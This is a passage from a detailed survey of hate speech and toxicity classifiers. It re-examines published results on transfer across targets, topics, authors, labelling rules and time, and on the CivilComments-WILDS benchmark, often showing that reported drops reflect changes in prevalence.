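A program that flags every post would score 0.46 on each of these corpora. Only 10 of the 90 transfers between different identities scored higher, so most of the classifiers must have missed many hateful posts. For example, the classifier trained on antisemitic posts scored 0.14 on posts about women. If its precision was at least as high as random flagging would give, it found fewer than one in ten of the hateful posts.

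The vocabulary helps explain this. Yoder and colleagues identified the words most typical of each corpus. Most were names for the targeted group, many of them slurs. Others came from the group's history or from stereotypes about it, such as "oven" and "gas" for Jews and "terrorist" and "bomb" for Muslims and Arabs. A classifier that relies on such words has few useful cues when the target changes.

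Transfer was better between related identities. Yoder and colleagues repeated the experiment with three broad categories. A classifier trained on hate about race or ethnicity scored 0.74 on hate about religion, only 5 points below the classifier trained on religion. On hate about gender and sexuality it scored 0.42, a target drop of 29 points. They suggest that race and religion are close because people who post hate often conflate them, for instance by treating Muslims and Arabs as one group. Posts that fitted two categories went into both corpora, which may also have raised the scores a little.

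Differences in corpus size complicate these comparisons. The classifier trained on hate against women scored 0.59 on hate against men, while the one trained on hate against men scored 0.47, but the first had about 28,000 training posts and the second had 1,800. Yoder and colleagues doubt that size matters much overall. Their view fits the fact that the LGBTQ+ corpus is twice the size of the antisemitic one and transfers about as badly.

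Training set size is a bigger problem for the finding that a group's social power matters less than its demographic category. A classifier trained on hate against marginalized groups scored 0.61 on hate against dominant groups, slightly above the 0.58 of a classifier trained on hate against dominant groups. That second classifier scored 0.42 on hate against marginalized groups, where the first scored 0.73. But the first classifier had 21 times as many training posts, which may explain why it did slightly better on hate against dominant groups.

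In real posts, what people say tends to vary with the target they name. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) introduces a benchmark called TARGET that separates the two. One test pairs new targets with familiar threats, insults and dehumanizing comparisons, another pairs familiar targets with new expressions of these kinds, and a third makes both new. Generating the text with language models makes such clean combinations possible, but the text may lack the stereotypes about particular groups that appear in real posts.

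### What the comments are about

A change of topic lowers a classifier's score less than a change of target does, at least by the measure Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz used in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*. They collected 20,000 English and 20,000 Turkish tweets on each of five topics (religion, gender, race, politics and sports). Because every tweet came from one platform and annotators applied one set of guidelines, little besides the topic differed. On average, a classifier trained on one topic and tested on another scored 96% as high as a classifier trained on the test topic in English, and 92% as high in Turkish.

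These percentages overstate performance because the score is an F1 averaged over three classes (hateful, offensive and normal) and weighted by class size, and only 7% of the English tweets are hateful. A program that labeled every tweet normal would reach 58% to 75% of the English scores. Offensive tweets also share much of their vocabulary across topics, since people use similar swear words about referees and ministers. Yoder and colleagues measured F1 on hateful posts alone, where failures are easier to see.

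Toraman and colleagues report that sports transfers worst, but the source drop is misleading here because sports tweets are easier to classify. In English, the sports classifier scored on average 11% lower on other topics than on its own, compared with 5% for the politics classifier. But the sports classifier reached 94% of what classifiers trained on those other topics scored, and the politics classifier reached 95%.

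The harmless comments in a corpus have topics too. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko studied these in a corpus of 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They ran a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and sorted its 20 topics by hand. Eleven were about running Wikipedia, such as citing sources, deleting articles and blocking vandals. These accounted for 58% of the harmless comments, but only 21% of the harmless tweets in the Founta corpus resembled them.

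A classifier can therefore learn to associate harmless comments with editing. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained BERT only on the Wikipedia-specific topics, it flagged a large share of normal tweets, apparently because the tweets were about other topics. The researchers then trained BERT on the whole corpus and on two reduced versions of it, and measured its accuracy on five kinds of tweets.

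| Test tweets | Full corpus | Without harmless Wikipedia-specific comments | Without any Wikipedia-specific comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Hateful (Founta) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Racist (Waseem and Hovy) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy) | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Normal (Founta) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Removing harmless comments at random makes a classifier flag more, so it catches more abuse but also makes more mistakes on normal tweets. Removing some of the Wikipedia-specific comments instead raised accuracy on both abusive and normal tweets, so the class ratio can't explain the gain. The improvement is only 1 to 5 points, but macro F1 on Wikipedia stayed at 0.89. Removing all the Wikipedia-specific comments leaves fewer than half of the original 160,000 and gives similar results, except on racist tweets. The removal doesn't require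 labels, so a developer could do it before paying annotators.

### How a search term becomes a sign of abuse

Abuse is rare in random samples, so researchers often collect posts by searching for terms that tend to occur with it. Suppose 5% of all tweets that mention football are abusive. A researcher searches for phrases that are common in complaints about female commentators and finds 400 tweets that mention football, 360 of them abusive. Even if the annotators label every tweet correctly, 90% of the football tweets in the corpus are abusive, and a classifier trained on it can lower its loss by treating "football" as a sign of abuse.

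The Waseem and Hovy corpus has many sexist tweets about women in sports. When Wiegand and colleagues ranked its words by how strongly they were associated with abuse, "commentator" came first and "football" third. The top words in the same ranking for the Founta corpus are mostly swear words and slurs. Wiegand and colleagues then ran a classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy corpus on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were.

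Such words also raise the score on the corpus's own test set. When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words that had no obvious connection with abuse, macro F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.75. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 0.76. They chose the 25 words from the 100 most strongly associated with abuse, so other such words probably remain in the corpus. They found similar associations in two other corpora built around chosen topics. "Hollywood" predicted antisemitism in one, and ordinary Arabic first names predicted abuse in the other.

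These comparisons involve corpora from different sources, which may differ in ways other than sampling. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore applied two sampling methods to each of two corpora. They drew 20,000 comments at random and another 20,000 that contained topic words such as "immigration" or "feminism", then trained and tested an SVM within each sample. On Wikipedia comments, F1 on the abusive class was 0.66 for the random samples and 0.52 for the topic samples. On Civil Comments, the corpus behind CivilComments-WILDS, it was 0.34 and 0.29. F1 differed more between the corpora than between the sampling methods, so Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text matters more than the sampling method.

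Their experiment tests a mild form of the problem. Selecting every comment that mentions feminism from a broadly collected corpus doesn't change the share of those comments that are abusive, but a search that favours hateful uses of the word does. Abuse made up 6% and 9% of their topic samples, compared with 35% of the Waseem and Hovy corpus. They also trained and tested each classifier on the same kind of sample, so the scores measure how hard a sample is to classify and are weak evidence of how well a classifier trained on it would transfer.

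### When a few people wrote most of the abuse

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, found that two users wrote 65% of the hateful tweets in the Waseem and Hovy corpus, and only eight users wrote all of the racist ones. A program that flagged everything by those two users and nothing else would have an F1 of 0.79 on hateful tweets. A classifier that reads only the text can still learn an author's favourite subjects and phrases. A random split puts tweets by the same people in both the training and the test data, so learning these habits can raise the classifier's test score.

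Arango and colleagues retested two published neural network classifiers. On random splits, after unrelated mistakes in the original code were corrected, the classifiers reached F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.76 on the racist and sexist classes. The researchers then merged the two classes into one and split the corpus so that no user appeared in both the training and test sets. F1 on hateful tweets fell to 0.24 for one classifier and 0.07 for the other. Separating users also separates some topics, because each prolific user kept returning to the same ones, so the drop reflects both changes.

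Arango and colleagues then tried to repair the corpus by limiting each user to 250 tweets per class and adding hateful tweets from the Davidson corpus. This left 7,006 tweets, about half the original number. On HatEval, the corpus of tweets about women and immigrants, F1 on hateful tweets rose from 0.21 to 0.53 for one classifier and from 0.22 to 0.62 for the other. They attribute the improvement to the better distribution of users.

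Much of that gain probably comes from flagging more tweets. The share of hateful tweets in the training data rose from 32% to 42%, and the first classifier's recall rose from 13% to 64% while its precision fell from 69% to 45%. Since 42% of HatEval is hateful, flagging tweets at random would give almost the same precision, and flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 0.59. Macro F1 rose by only 4 and 7 points for the two classifiers. The evidence that more authors improve transfer is therefore much weaker than the evidence, from the test with separate authors, that author overlap inflates scores.

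### When the labelling rules conflict

"You're an idiot" is toxic under the rule for the Wikipedia corpus, which covers general rudeness. Under Waseem and Hovy's rule, it is "neither" racist nor sexist, and "neither" becomes "non-toxic" when a researcher converts the labels to a common scheme. Conversely, a polite tweet defending xenophobia is racist under Waseem and Hovy's rule but can be non-toxic under the Wikipedia rule. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko left the "neither" class out of their test set because it mixes harmless tweets with other kinds of abuse.

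The Wikipedia classifier did well on tweets that Founta's annotators labeled abusive using a definition close to Wikipedia's, but badly on Waseem and Hovy's racist and sexist tweets. Conflicting labeling rules could explain this difference, but so could unfamiliar targets and subtler wording. The classifier caught every sexist tweet in the topic made up mostly of swear words.

Stronger evidence comes from giving annotators the same text under different instructions. In an experiment by Sap and colleagues (2019), described by Razo and Kübler, annotators labelled fewer tweets in African-American English as abusive when the instructions drew their attention to the dialect and the author's likely race. People even disagree about single words. Razo and Kübler had a crowdsourced list of abusive words checked by three native speakers, who disputed 269 entries, including "aloof" and "gossip". Correcting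 the list reduced the share of abusive posts containing a listed word from 68% to 32% in a sample of Civil Comments.

Classifiers trained on different corpora can also disagree about a text. To build a system that rewrites toxic comments, Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, had ChatGPT write a harmless version of each toxic comment and a toxic version of each harmless one. They then trained six toxicity classifiers, each on a different dataset, and kept a pair only if at least one classifier flagged the toxic version and none flagged the harmless one. This removed 28% of about 22,600 pairs. Some of these were probably bad rewrites or ordinary classifier errors, so conflicts between the datasets' labeling rules likely account for less than 28%.

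Conflicting rules put a limit on any classifier that sees only the text. Suppose two sites receive the same mix of comments and their rules disagree on a share *c* of them. The classifier gives each disputed comment one label, which is wrong on one of the sites. Its error rates on the two sites therefore satisfy

$$e_A + e_B \ge c .$$

If two sites' rules disagree on 10% of comments, a single classifier used on both will have an error rate of at least 5% on one of them, however it is trained. Pooling the two sites' data doesn't remove this error. Suppose site A labels a type of comment toxic, site B doesn't, and 80% of the training labels for such comments come from A. A classifier that minimizes average loss will give them a score near 0.8, so with a threshold of 0.5 it will apply A's rule on both sites. Adding more data in the same proportion only brings the score closer to 0.8.

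The limit disappears if the classifier also receives the name of the site or the text of its policy. Karan and Šnajder provided this kind of information by using separate word weights for each corpus. Sometimes the comment reveals the site, for example by mentioning a Wikipedia template, but a plain insult could come from any site.

### Which problems more data can solve

More comments from the same source help little once a corpus is reasonably large. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko expanded a balanced training set from 10,000 to 30,000 Wikipedia comments, and accuracy on tweets did not change. Toraman and colleagues found that training on a fifth of their training tweets gave 98% of the full performance in English and 97% in Turkish, though their test tweets covered the same topics as the training tweets.

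Data that covers the missing targets and topics is more useful. Yoder's classifier scored 0.80 on antisemitic posts after training on such posts, but 0.33 after training on anti-Black ones. Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023) found in *What Did You Learn To Hate?* that combining datasets to cover more of the unfamiliar topics makes hate speech detection more reliable. A developer first needs to know which targets the existing data covers, but Yoder and colleagues note that many common datasets don't record this.

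Repeating the same search would reproduce the problems of misleading search terms and overlapping authors, so fixing them requires different sampling. Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding random tweets that contain the suspicious words. Most tweets about football, for example, are harmless, so including them weakens the word's association with abuse. They also suggest limiting the number of posts per author. Toraman and colleagues limited each user's contribution, and their 100,000 English tweets come from more than 85,000 users. Abuse without abusive words may need its own datasets. *Implicitly abusive language*, a position paper, argues that such abuse is hard to learn from existing datasets and proposes dividing it into subtypes and studying each separately.

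When labels conflict, the site must decide which rule to apply and replace the old labels that disagree with it. To estimate how many labels need replacing, a developer can have annotators relabel a few hundred of the old comments under the new rule. Some labels would change even under the old rule, because annotators disagree. In Toraman and colleagues' dataset of English tweets, all five annotators gave the same label to only about 38% of the tweets, despite shared guidelines. The same annotators should therefore label the sample under both rules, so that the developer can separate the effect of the new rule from the effect of changing annotators.

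## How accuracy changes over time

A classifier can lose accuracy even on the platform it was trained on, because the comments there change from year to year. Researchers estimate this loss by training on older posts and testing on newer ones. Reported losses range from almost nothing to about 30 points of F1, but some of the large ones mostly reflect a falling share of toxic posts.

### What changes from year to year

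News events bring new topics and new targets. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) found the word "corona" 123 times in reader comments from a large German newspaper in January and February 2020, and 3,019 times in the next two months. Events also produce new words, such as "long covid", and old words acquire new meanings. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", the name of a kind of ham, which became a political insult.

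The same comment can also get a different label as norms change, for example when a newspaper tightens its rules or a group reclaims a slur. Justen and colleagues call this real drift, another name for concept shift. They contrast it with virtual drift, in which only the incoming text or the share of abusive comments changes.

Changes in norms are harder to study than changes in topic because researchers usually label a whole corpus at once. If annotators label tweets from 2013 and 2015 in the same month of 2016, all the labels reflect the norms of 2016. The German comments are an exception, since their labels are the decisions that the newspaper's moderators made before publication. Relabeling old posts years later would not isolate the change in norms either. *Temporal and second language influence on intra-annotator agreement and stability* points out that people rarely judge consistently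 over time, although most research assumes that an annotator's labels are stable.

### Random and chronological splits

A random split assigns posts to the training or test set by chance, so both sets cover the same period. Suppose a scandal produces 1,000 abusive posts in one week. With a random split, the classifier might train on 800 of them and be tested on the other 200. A chronological split trains on older posts and tests on newer ones, so all 1,000 usually end up in the same set. This is closer to real use, where incoming posts are always newer than the training data.

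Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, compared the two kinds of split on five corpora in four languages. For the chronological split, they sorted the abusive and non-abusive posts separately by date. They trained on the oldest 70% of each class, tested on the newest 15%, and used the posts in between to decide when to stop training. This keeps the share of abusive posts the same in every set, so a change in that share cannot cause a drop in performance. But the two classes can have different cutoff dates, so some non-abusive training posts may be newer than some abusive test posts.

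For each corpus, they trained a logistic regression on word counts and fine-tuned a neural language model. They used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT pretrained on more text, for English and a version of BERT for the other languages. The table shows macro F1, averaged over five training runs.

| Corpus | Period | Neural model, random | Neural model, chronological | Logistic regression, random | Logistic regression, chronological |
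|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets (Waseem and Hovy) | 33 months | 0.833 | 0.663 | 0.792 | 0.632 |
| English tweets (Founta) | 10 days | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.854 |
| Italian tweets | 26 months | 0.749 | 0.651 | 0.754 | 0.717 |
| Spanish tweets | 10 months | 0.734 | 0.727 | 0.706 | 0.718 |
| Chinese Weibo posts | 8 years | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.730 | 0.685 |

RoBERTa lost 17 points on the Waseem and Hovy corpus and half a point on the Founta corpus, whose tweets span only ten days. Jin and colleagues conclude that longer periods lead to larger losses, except on the Weibo posts, where BERT lost 0.7 points in eight years.

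Five corpora are too few to establish such a rule, especially as they also differ in language, size and collection method. The ranking also depends on the model. Logistic regression lost more on the Weibo posts than on the Italian tweets, while BERT lost far more on the Italian tweets. Logistic regression, the simpler model, even outperformed BERT on the newer Italian tweets.

### Topics, authors and difficulty in the Waseem and Hovy corpus

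Much of the 17-point loss seems to come from tweets about the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*. Waseem and Hovy used the show's hashtag as one of their search terms, and tweets about it appear in the corpus only from 2015. The test period of the chronological split begins in March of that year. The most typical words in that period's abusive tweets include "#mkr" and the names of two contestants, Kat and Andre. These words are rare in the older tweets used to train the classifier.

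Jin and colleagues also tested a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on 11 datasets of hateful and toxic text. Its macro F1 fell by 13 points. Its recall on abusive tweets fell from 84% to 40%, while its precision rose from 83% to 88%. For example, it missed a tweet calling Kat "a horrible person", which the annotators, who knew the show, had labelled sexist. It did better when a tweet about the show also contained a word like "girls" or "blondes". Since precision rose, a lower threshold might recover some of the missed tweets, but the reported scores don't show how many.

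The Weibo corpus also contains new vocabulary in later years, but its creators searched for general terms such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination". The words most typical of its later abusive posts are general too, such as "misogyny" and "female manager". Jin and colleagues therefore suggest collecting data with general search terms instead of the names of current events.

Deleting topic words from the Waseem and Hovy corpus, most of them names and hashtags from the show, did little to improve accuracy on newer tweets. The best set of deletions shrank the gap between the two splits from 12.9 to 9.9 points, but mostly because the score on the random split fell from 0.876 to 0.850. The score on the newer tweets rose only from 0.747 to 0.750.

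Differences in which users wrote the tweets may explain another part of the loss. Arango and colleagues showed that scores on this corpus depend heavily on whether the same few prolific users appear in both the training and test sets. A chronological split may put all of a user's tweets in one set, depending on when that user was active. Jin and colleagues did not test this explanation. One could test it by keeping each user's tweets in a single set under both kinds of split and checking how much of the gap remains.

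The newer tweets were probably not inherently harder to classify. Jin and colleagues also tested OpenAssistant, a 30-billion-parameter language model, on both test sets, giving it only an instruction to identify abusive text. Because it was not trained on a particular period of the corpus, it should score similarly on both sets if they are equally difficult. It scored 0.643 on the random test set and 0.715 on the newer one. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to more explicit abuse in the newer test tweets, 8.4% of which contain a swear word, compared with 5.6% of the random ones. The 17-point drop may therefore understate how much the older training data hurt performance. However, OpenAssistant did poorly on both sets, and tweets that are easy for it are not necessarily easy for a classifier trained on this corpus.

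### Old and new training data on the same test comments

Justen and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal test sets by changing only the training data. They had 256,173 comments from November 2018 to June 2020, of which moderators had rejected 6.5%. They trained one classifier on comments from the first year and another on the same number of comments drawn at random from the whole period. They tested both on the same comments from the last eight months, none of which was in either training set.

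The classifier trained only on older comments had an F1 of 0.590, about 4 points lower than the 0.632 of the classifier trained partly on recent ones. This gap probably understates the value of recent data, because two thirds of the second classifier's training comments were also from the first year.

The monthly scores fell much more than this. The older-data classifier fell 18 points, from 0.655 in November 2019 to 0.473 in June 2020. But the second classifier also fell, from 0.693 to 0.572. The gap between them grew from 4 to 10 points, so outdated training data accounts directly for only about 6 of the 18 points. The later comments may also have been harder to classify, or the share of rejected comments may have changed, since Justen and colleagues balanced the two classes over the whole dataset rather than within each month.

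The gap was largest in March 2020, at 12 points, when commenters began discussing the pandemic. The classifiers represented each comment by its use of 3,000 frequent words and word pairs, so they could not relate a new word like "Maskenpflicht" (mask mandate) to familiar ones. The gap might have been smaller with a pretrained language model, though the word would also have been new to a model pretrained before 2020.

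In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues divided the comments into five four-month periods, with 5,007 comments from each, and trained a classifier on every period. Classifiers lost up to 31 points of F1 on later periods but little or nothing on earlier ones. The researchers suggest this is because news coverage returns to old topics, so recent comments still mention them, while old comments can't mention topics that hadn't yet come up. Another possible reason is that the last period, from March to June 2020, was hard for most classifiers. Its difficulty can only lower scores on later periods, because no classifier was trained on data from after June 2020.

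### Recent data and more data

If old training data causes the loss, a site can replace it with recent data or add more data of any age. In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) compared these options for a service that monitors hate speech against immigrants, Muslims and Roma on Italian Twitter. Their older training set contained 11,009 tweets from 2015 to 2017. They tested on six monthly samples of about 2,000 tweets each, from September 2018 to February 2019.

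AlBERTo, a version of BERT for Italian tweets, was trained on the older tweets. Its F1 on hateful tweets fell from 0.557 in September to 0.330 in February, and an SVM's fell from 0.540 to 0.256. Justen and colleagues cite these drops as evidence that a classifier can become nearly unusable within six months.

However, the share of hateful tweets in the samples also fell, from 32.5% to 8.6%. In September, AlBERTo had a recall of 0.535 and a precision of 0.600, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.17. With the same recall and false positive rate, its F1 at February's prevalence would be 0.32, slightly below its actual score. The same calculation gives 0.25 for the SVM. The change in prevalence is therefore enough to explain the entire drop for both classifiers.

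The reason for the falling share is unclear. The same group of annotators labelled every month, but Florio and colleagues suspect that the labels became less consistent because the guidelines used examples from earlier years. If so, inconsistent labelling accounts for part of the apparent change in hate speech.

The comparison between training sets is more reliable because it uses the same test tweets. AlBERTo trained on either the month before the test, all earlier months since September 2018, or those months plus the older set. The table shows its macro F1.

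| Test month | Older set only | Previous month only | All recent months | All recent months and older set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | 0.674 | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.694 |
| November 2018 | 0.642 | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.684 |
| December 2018 | 0.628 | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.680 |
| January 2019 | 0.610 | 0.661 | 0.687 | 0.666 |
| February 2019 | 0.587 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.667 |

In February, training on 2,000 tweets from the previous month gave a score almost 9 points higher than training on 11,009 older ones. Using all five recent months instead of one raised the score by less than a point. Adding the older set helped in October, when recent data was scarce, but lowered the score by 1 to 2 points in every later month. For the SVM, adding the older set raised the score in the first three months and lowered it in the last two.

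Florio and colleagues attribute the advantage of recent tweets to their topics, which followed the news. In January 2019, for example, many tweets discussed a rescue ship that the Italian government had barred from its ports. But the recent tweets and the test tweets also came from the same collection process and included full messages, while the older sets cut off messages after 140 characters. Some of the 9 points may come from these differences rather than age. A site deciding how often to retrain a classifier would need to compare old and new data collected in the same way.

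### Words that become insults

Topics can change within a week, while new word meanings usually spread more slowly. McGillivray, Alahapperuma and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging time-dependent lexical features for offensive language detection*, tested whether a classifier can learn about changed meanings without new labels. They trained on OLID, whose tweets date from 2018 and 2019, and tested on a related corpus from 2020.

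The method compares unlabelled tweets from 2019 and 2020. For each year, it turns every word into a vector that reflects the words around it. It then aligns the two sets of vectors and measures how far each word's vector has moved. It also checks whether the word occurs in a larger share of negative tweets than before. A word that scores high on both measures has probably become more hostile, and the classifier receives this score as an additional feature.

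To check the method, the researchers compiled 21 words that people used offensively more often in the 2020 sample than in the 2019 one, including "karen", "simp" and "beta". In the 2019 sample, "beta" mostly referred to unfinished software, and none of its uses were offensive. Eight tweets in the 2020 sample used it to mean a weak or submissive man.

The original classifier, an SVM, had a macro F1 of 0.90 on the 2020 tweets. The version with the new features reached 0.91, as did the original classifier when trained on a much larger set of tweets from 2020. McGillivray and colleagues conclude that tracking meanings can replace new labels. But even the 2020 training data improved the score by only 0.01, so the method had almost no loss to repair. The new version also dropped the original's sentiment features and added one based on the length of offensive words, so even its 0.01 gain may not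 come from tracking changes in meaning.

Changed meanings seem to have caused few of the remaining errors. Two annotators sorted these errors into categories and agreed on 177 of them. In 96 cases, the classifier flagged a harmless tweet because it contained a word that is offensive in other contexts. In 20 cases, it missed an offensive word that was not on its list, and only some of those words had recently changed their meaning.

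Over a longer period, changes in what words mean could matter more. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, traced words that gained a derogatory meaning while keeping a neutral one. They began with 21,263 entries from existing lists of abusive words and compared American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 with online posts from 2001 to 2024. The online posts include the Civil Comments corpus, which covers only 2015 to 2017.

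The researchers kept words with both neutral and offensive dictionary definitions, then had language models judge each word twice, once as a linguist of the early 20th century and once as a modern one. A word became a candidate if the two judgments differed. Repeated runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their candidates, so they combined ten runs of each of two models, kept the words that both models found, and checked them by hand. The final list has 19 words, including "snowflake", "ratchet", "curry" and "pansy".

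Such words are a problem for any system that looks up words in a list, since blocking "snowflake" also blocks comments about the weather. A classifier that uses the surrounding words can often tell the meanings apart, but it needs examples of both. Franzese and colleagues did not test any classifiers, so the list does not show how much these words reduce accuracy. It also gives no rate of change, because the filters excluded many words on purpose and the gap between 1964 and 2001 makes it impossible to tell when most of the new meanings appeared. The method is also unlikely to find words that have become less offensive, because the old newspapers printed few slurs.

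### Language models on six years of Reddit posts

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and Perspective API, on English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. They prompted the language models to classify each post as "respectful" or "toxic" without training them on the dataset. Most models did worse on hateful posts from later years and better on non-hateful ones. GPT-4o had the highest average score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that the models rely on older word associations and miss newer ones.

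A change in prevalence produces the same pattern. One model in the study, FLAN-T5-small, had an F1 of zero on hateful posts in every year, while its F1 on the other posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. If it never answered "toxic", its recall on non-hateful posts was 1 and its precision was equal to their share, *q*. Its F1 on them was therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1}.$$

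This gives a non-hateful share of 50% in 2017 and 71% in 2022, so the hateful share fell from about 50% to 29%.

The scores also reveal how many posts each year contains. Write $F_h$ and $F_n$ for a model's F1 on hateful and non-hateful posts. Its overall error rate is then

$$E = \left(1 + \frac{F_h}{2(1-F_h)} + \frac{F_n}{2(1-F_n)}\right)^{-1}.$$

GPT-4o misclassified 25% of the 2017 posts, correctly flagged 40%, and correctly passed 35%. Because each model's percentages must correspond to whole numbers of posts, the scores indicate roughly how many posts were tested. They fit 120 posts in 2017, 214 in 2018, and between 414 and 867 in each later year. The reported decline therefore starts from 2017 scores on only about 60 hateful and 60 non-hateful posts.

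From these numbers, we can calculate what each model would have scored in 2022 if the hateful share had changed but the model's recall and false positive rate had stayed at their 2017 values.

| Model and score | 2017 | 2022, predicted from prevalence alone | 2022, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, F1 on hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, F1 on other posts | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| mT0-large, F1 on hateful posts | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
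| mT0-large, F1 on other posts | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Perspective API, F1 on hateful posts | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Perspective API, F1 on other posts | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Changes in prevalence could explain 12 or 13 of the 16 points that GPT-4o lost on hateful posts. For mT0-large, the paper's example of the long-term decline, they could explain the entire drop. GPT-4o still found about 80% of hateful posts in 2022, as it had in 2017, but its false positive rate rose from about 30% to 36%. The 2017 data had only 60 non-hateful posts, so that increase could easily be due to chance.

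The experiment also provides little evidence about how a model performs on posts newer than its training data. GPT-4o's training data extends to October 2023, so it may cover every event and insult that the posts mention. A chronological test of such a model would need posts written after its cutoff.

In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested the effect of new words alone. They took 341 pairs of sentences from an existing benchmark, in which the second sentence replaces one word with a neologism from 2020 to 2023 but keeps the meaning. They labelled the sentences for hate speech and measured how often each model classified the two sentences in a pair differently. Six of the 20 models did so for more than 10% of the pairs. The rate was 9.4% for GPT-4o and 2.9% for Perspective API. Some models had a rate of zero because they gave every sentence the same label.

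These rates show that the choice of word affects a model's answer, but they don't show that the word's newness does. Replacing a word with a familiar synonym can also change the answer, and a second set of such replacements would show how often. The pairs are still easier to interpret than the yearly scores, because prevalence and topic stay the same.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared how the models rank on the two experiments and on four standard hate speech benchmarks without dates. The rank correlations range from −0.31 to 0.19, and they conclude that standard benchmarks are unreliable predictors of performance over time. But with 20 models, all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, and several extend from about −0.6 to above 0.1, so the data is compatible with a moderate negative relationship, none, or in some cases a positive one. The standard benchmarks correlate with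 one another at only 0.36 on average, and an interval around that value for a single pair would also include zero.

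## How CivilComments-WILDS is built and scored

CivilComments-WILDS takes its training and test comments from the same websites and years, so it does not measure how a classifier handles the change in comments that comes with a new platform or a later year. It differs from an ordinary test only in its scoring. Researchers group the comments by the identities they mention and report accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, rather than average accuracy over all comments.

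Koh and colleagues assembled WILDS because many earlier benchmarks used artificial shifts, such as changing the colours of handwritten digits. They looked for shifts that occur in practice and substantially lower the accuracy of standard models. The training data also had to contain enough information for a better method to succeed. Five of the ten datasets test models on unseen domains, such as new hospitals, and four others combine this with subpopulation shift. CivilComments-WILDS is the only one that tests subpopulation shift alone.

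Because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large performance drops, WILDS can't show how common such drops are. For example, they examined shifts across years and product categories in product reviews, but left them out because sentiment classifiers lost little accuracy. For toxicity, they had evidence that classifiers mishandle mentions of demographic groups and a large corpus in which people had labelled those mentions.

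### Identity words as misleading cues

Much of that evidence comes from Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They had trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and it gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share, Bayes' rule gives

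$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{“gay”}) = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58 .$$

More than half of the comments containing the word were therefore toxic, which made it a misleading cue, like "football" in the Waseem and Hovy corpus. For "black", the same calculation gives 11%, hardly more than the share for all comments.

Dixon and colleagues tried to remove the association by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all harmless, that contained the affected words to the training data. They tested the resulting model on 77,000 sentences made by inserting identity words into templates, half of them toxic ("I hate all ...") and half harmless ("I am ..."). AUC on these sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while adding the same number of randomly chosen passages lowered it to 0.946. AUC on ordinary comments stayed at about 0.96.

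Jigsaw used this method in a later version of Perspective's toxicity model, and Borkan and colleagues compared it with the original. A toxic template sentence about some other identity outscored a harmless one containing the word "homosexual" only 43% of the time in the original model, but 91% of the time in the later version. But on real comments, the improvement was mostly limited to those under 100 characters, the length for which Jigsaw had added the most training data. Borkan and colleagues concluded that real comments reveal more bias than templates do, which is a reason to build a test set from real comments.

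*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that Perspective still flagged such words disproportionately. "Gay" occurred in 4.1% of the machine-written texts that Perspective scored above 0.5, compared with 0.7% of all the texts. One of the researchers inspected 50 texts and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. So a word can be overrepresented among flagged texts partly because people, or language models, do use it in abuse.

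### From a news-site plug-in to a competition

Civil Comments was a commenting plug-in for independent news sites. According to Coral's *Civil Comments*, anyone who wanted to post had to rate other people's comments for quality and civility, then reconsider their own comment before it could go to the moderators or appear on the site. This procedure may have discouraged open abuse. If so, a classifier's training data from this corpus would contain less of it than the comments on a site without such checks.

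The plug-in closed in December 2017, and its operators released the public comments for research. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"*, the comments date from 2015 to 2017 and come from about 50 English-language news sites. Anyone may use the original archive, Civil Research Data (2018), without restriction. It includes timestamps and article IDs but no user IDs, so researchers can't check whether a few users wrote many of the toxic comments, as Arango and colleagues did for the Waseem and Hovy corpus.

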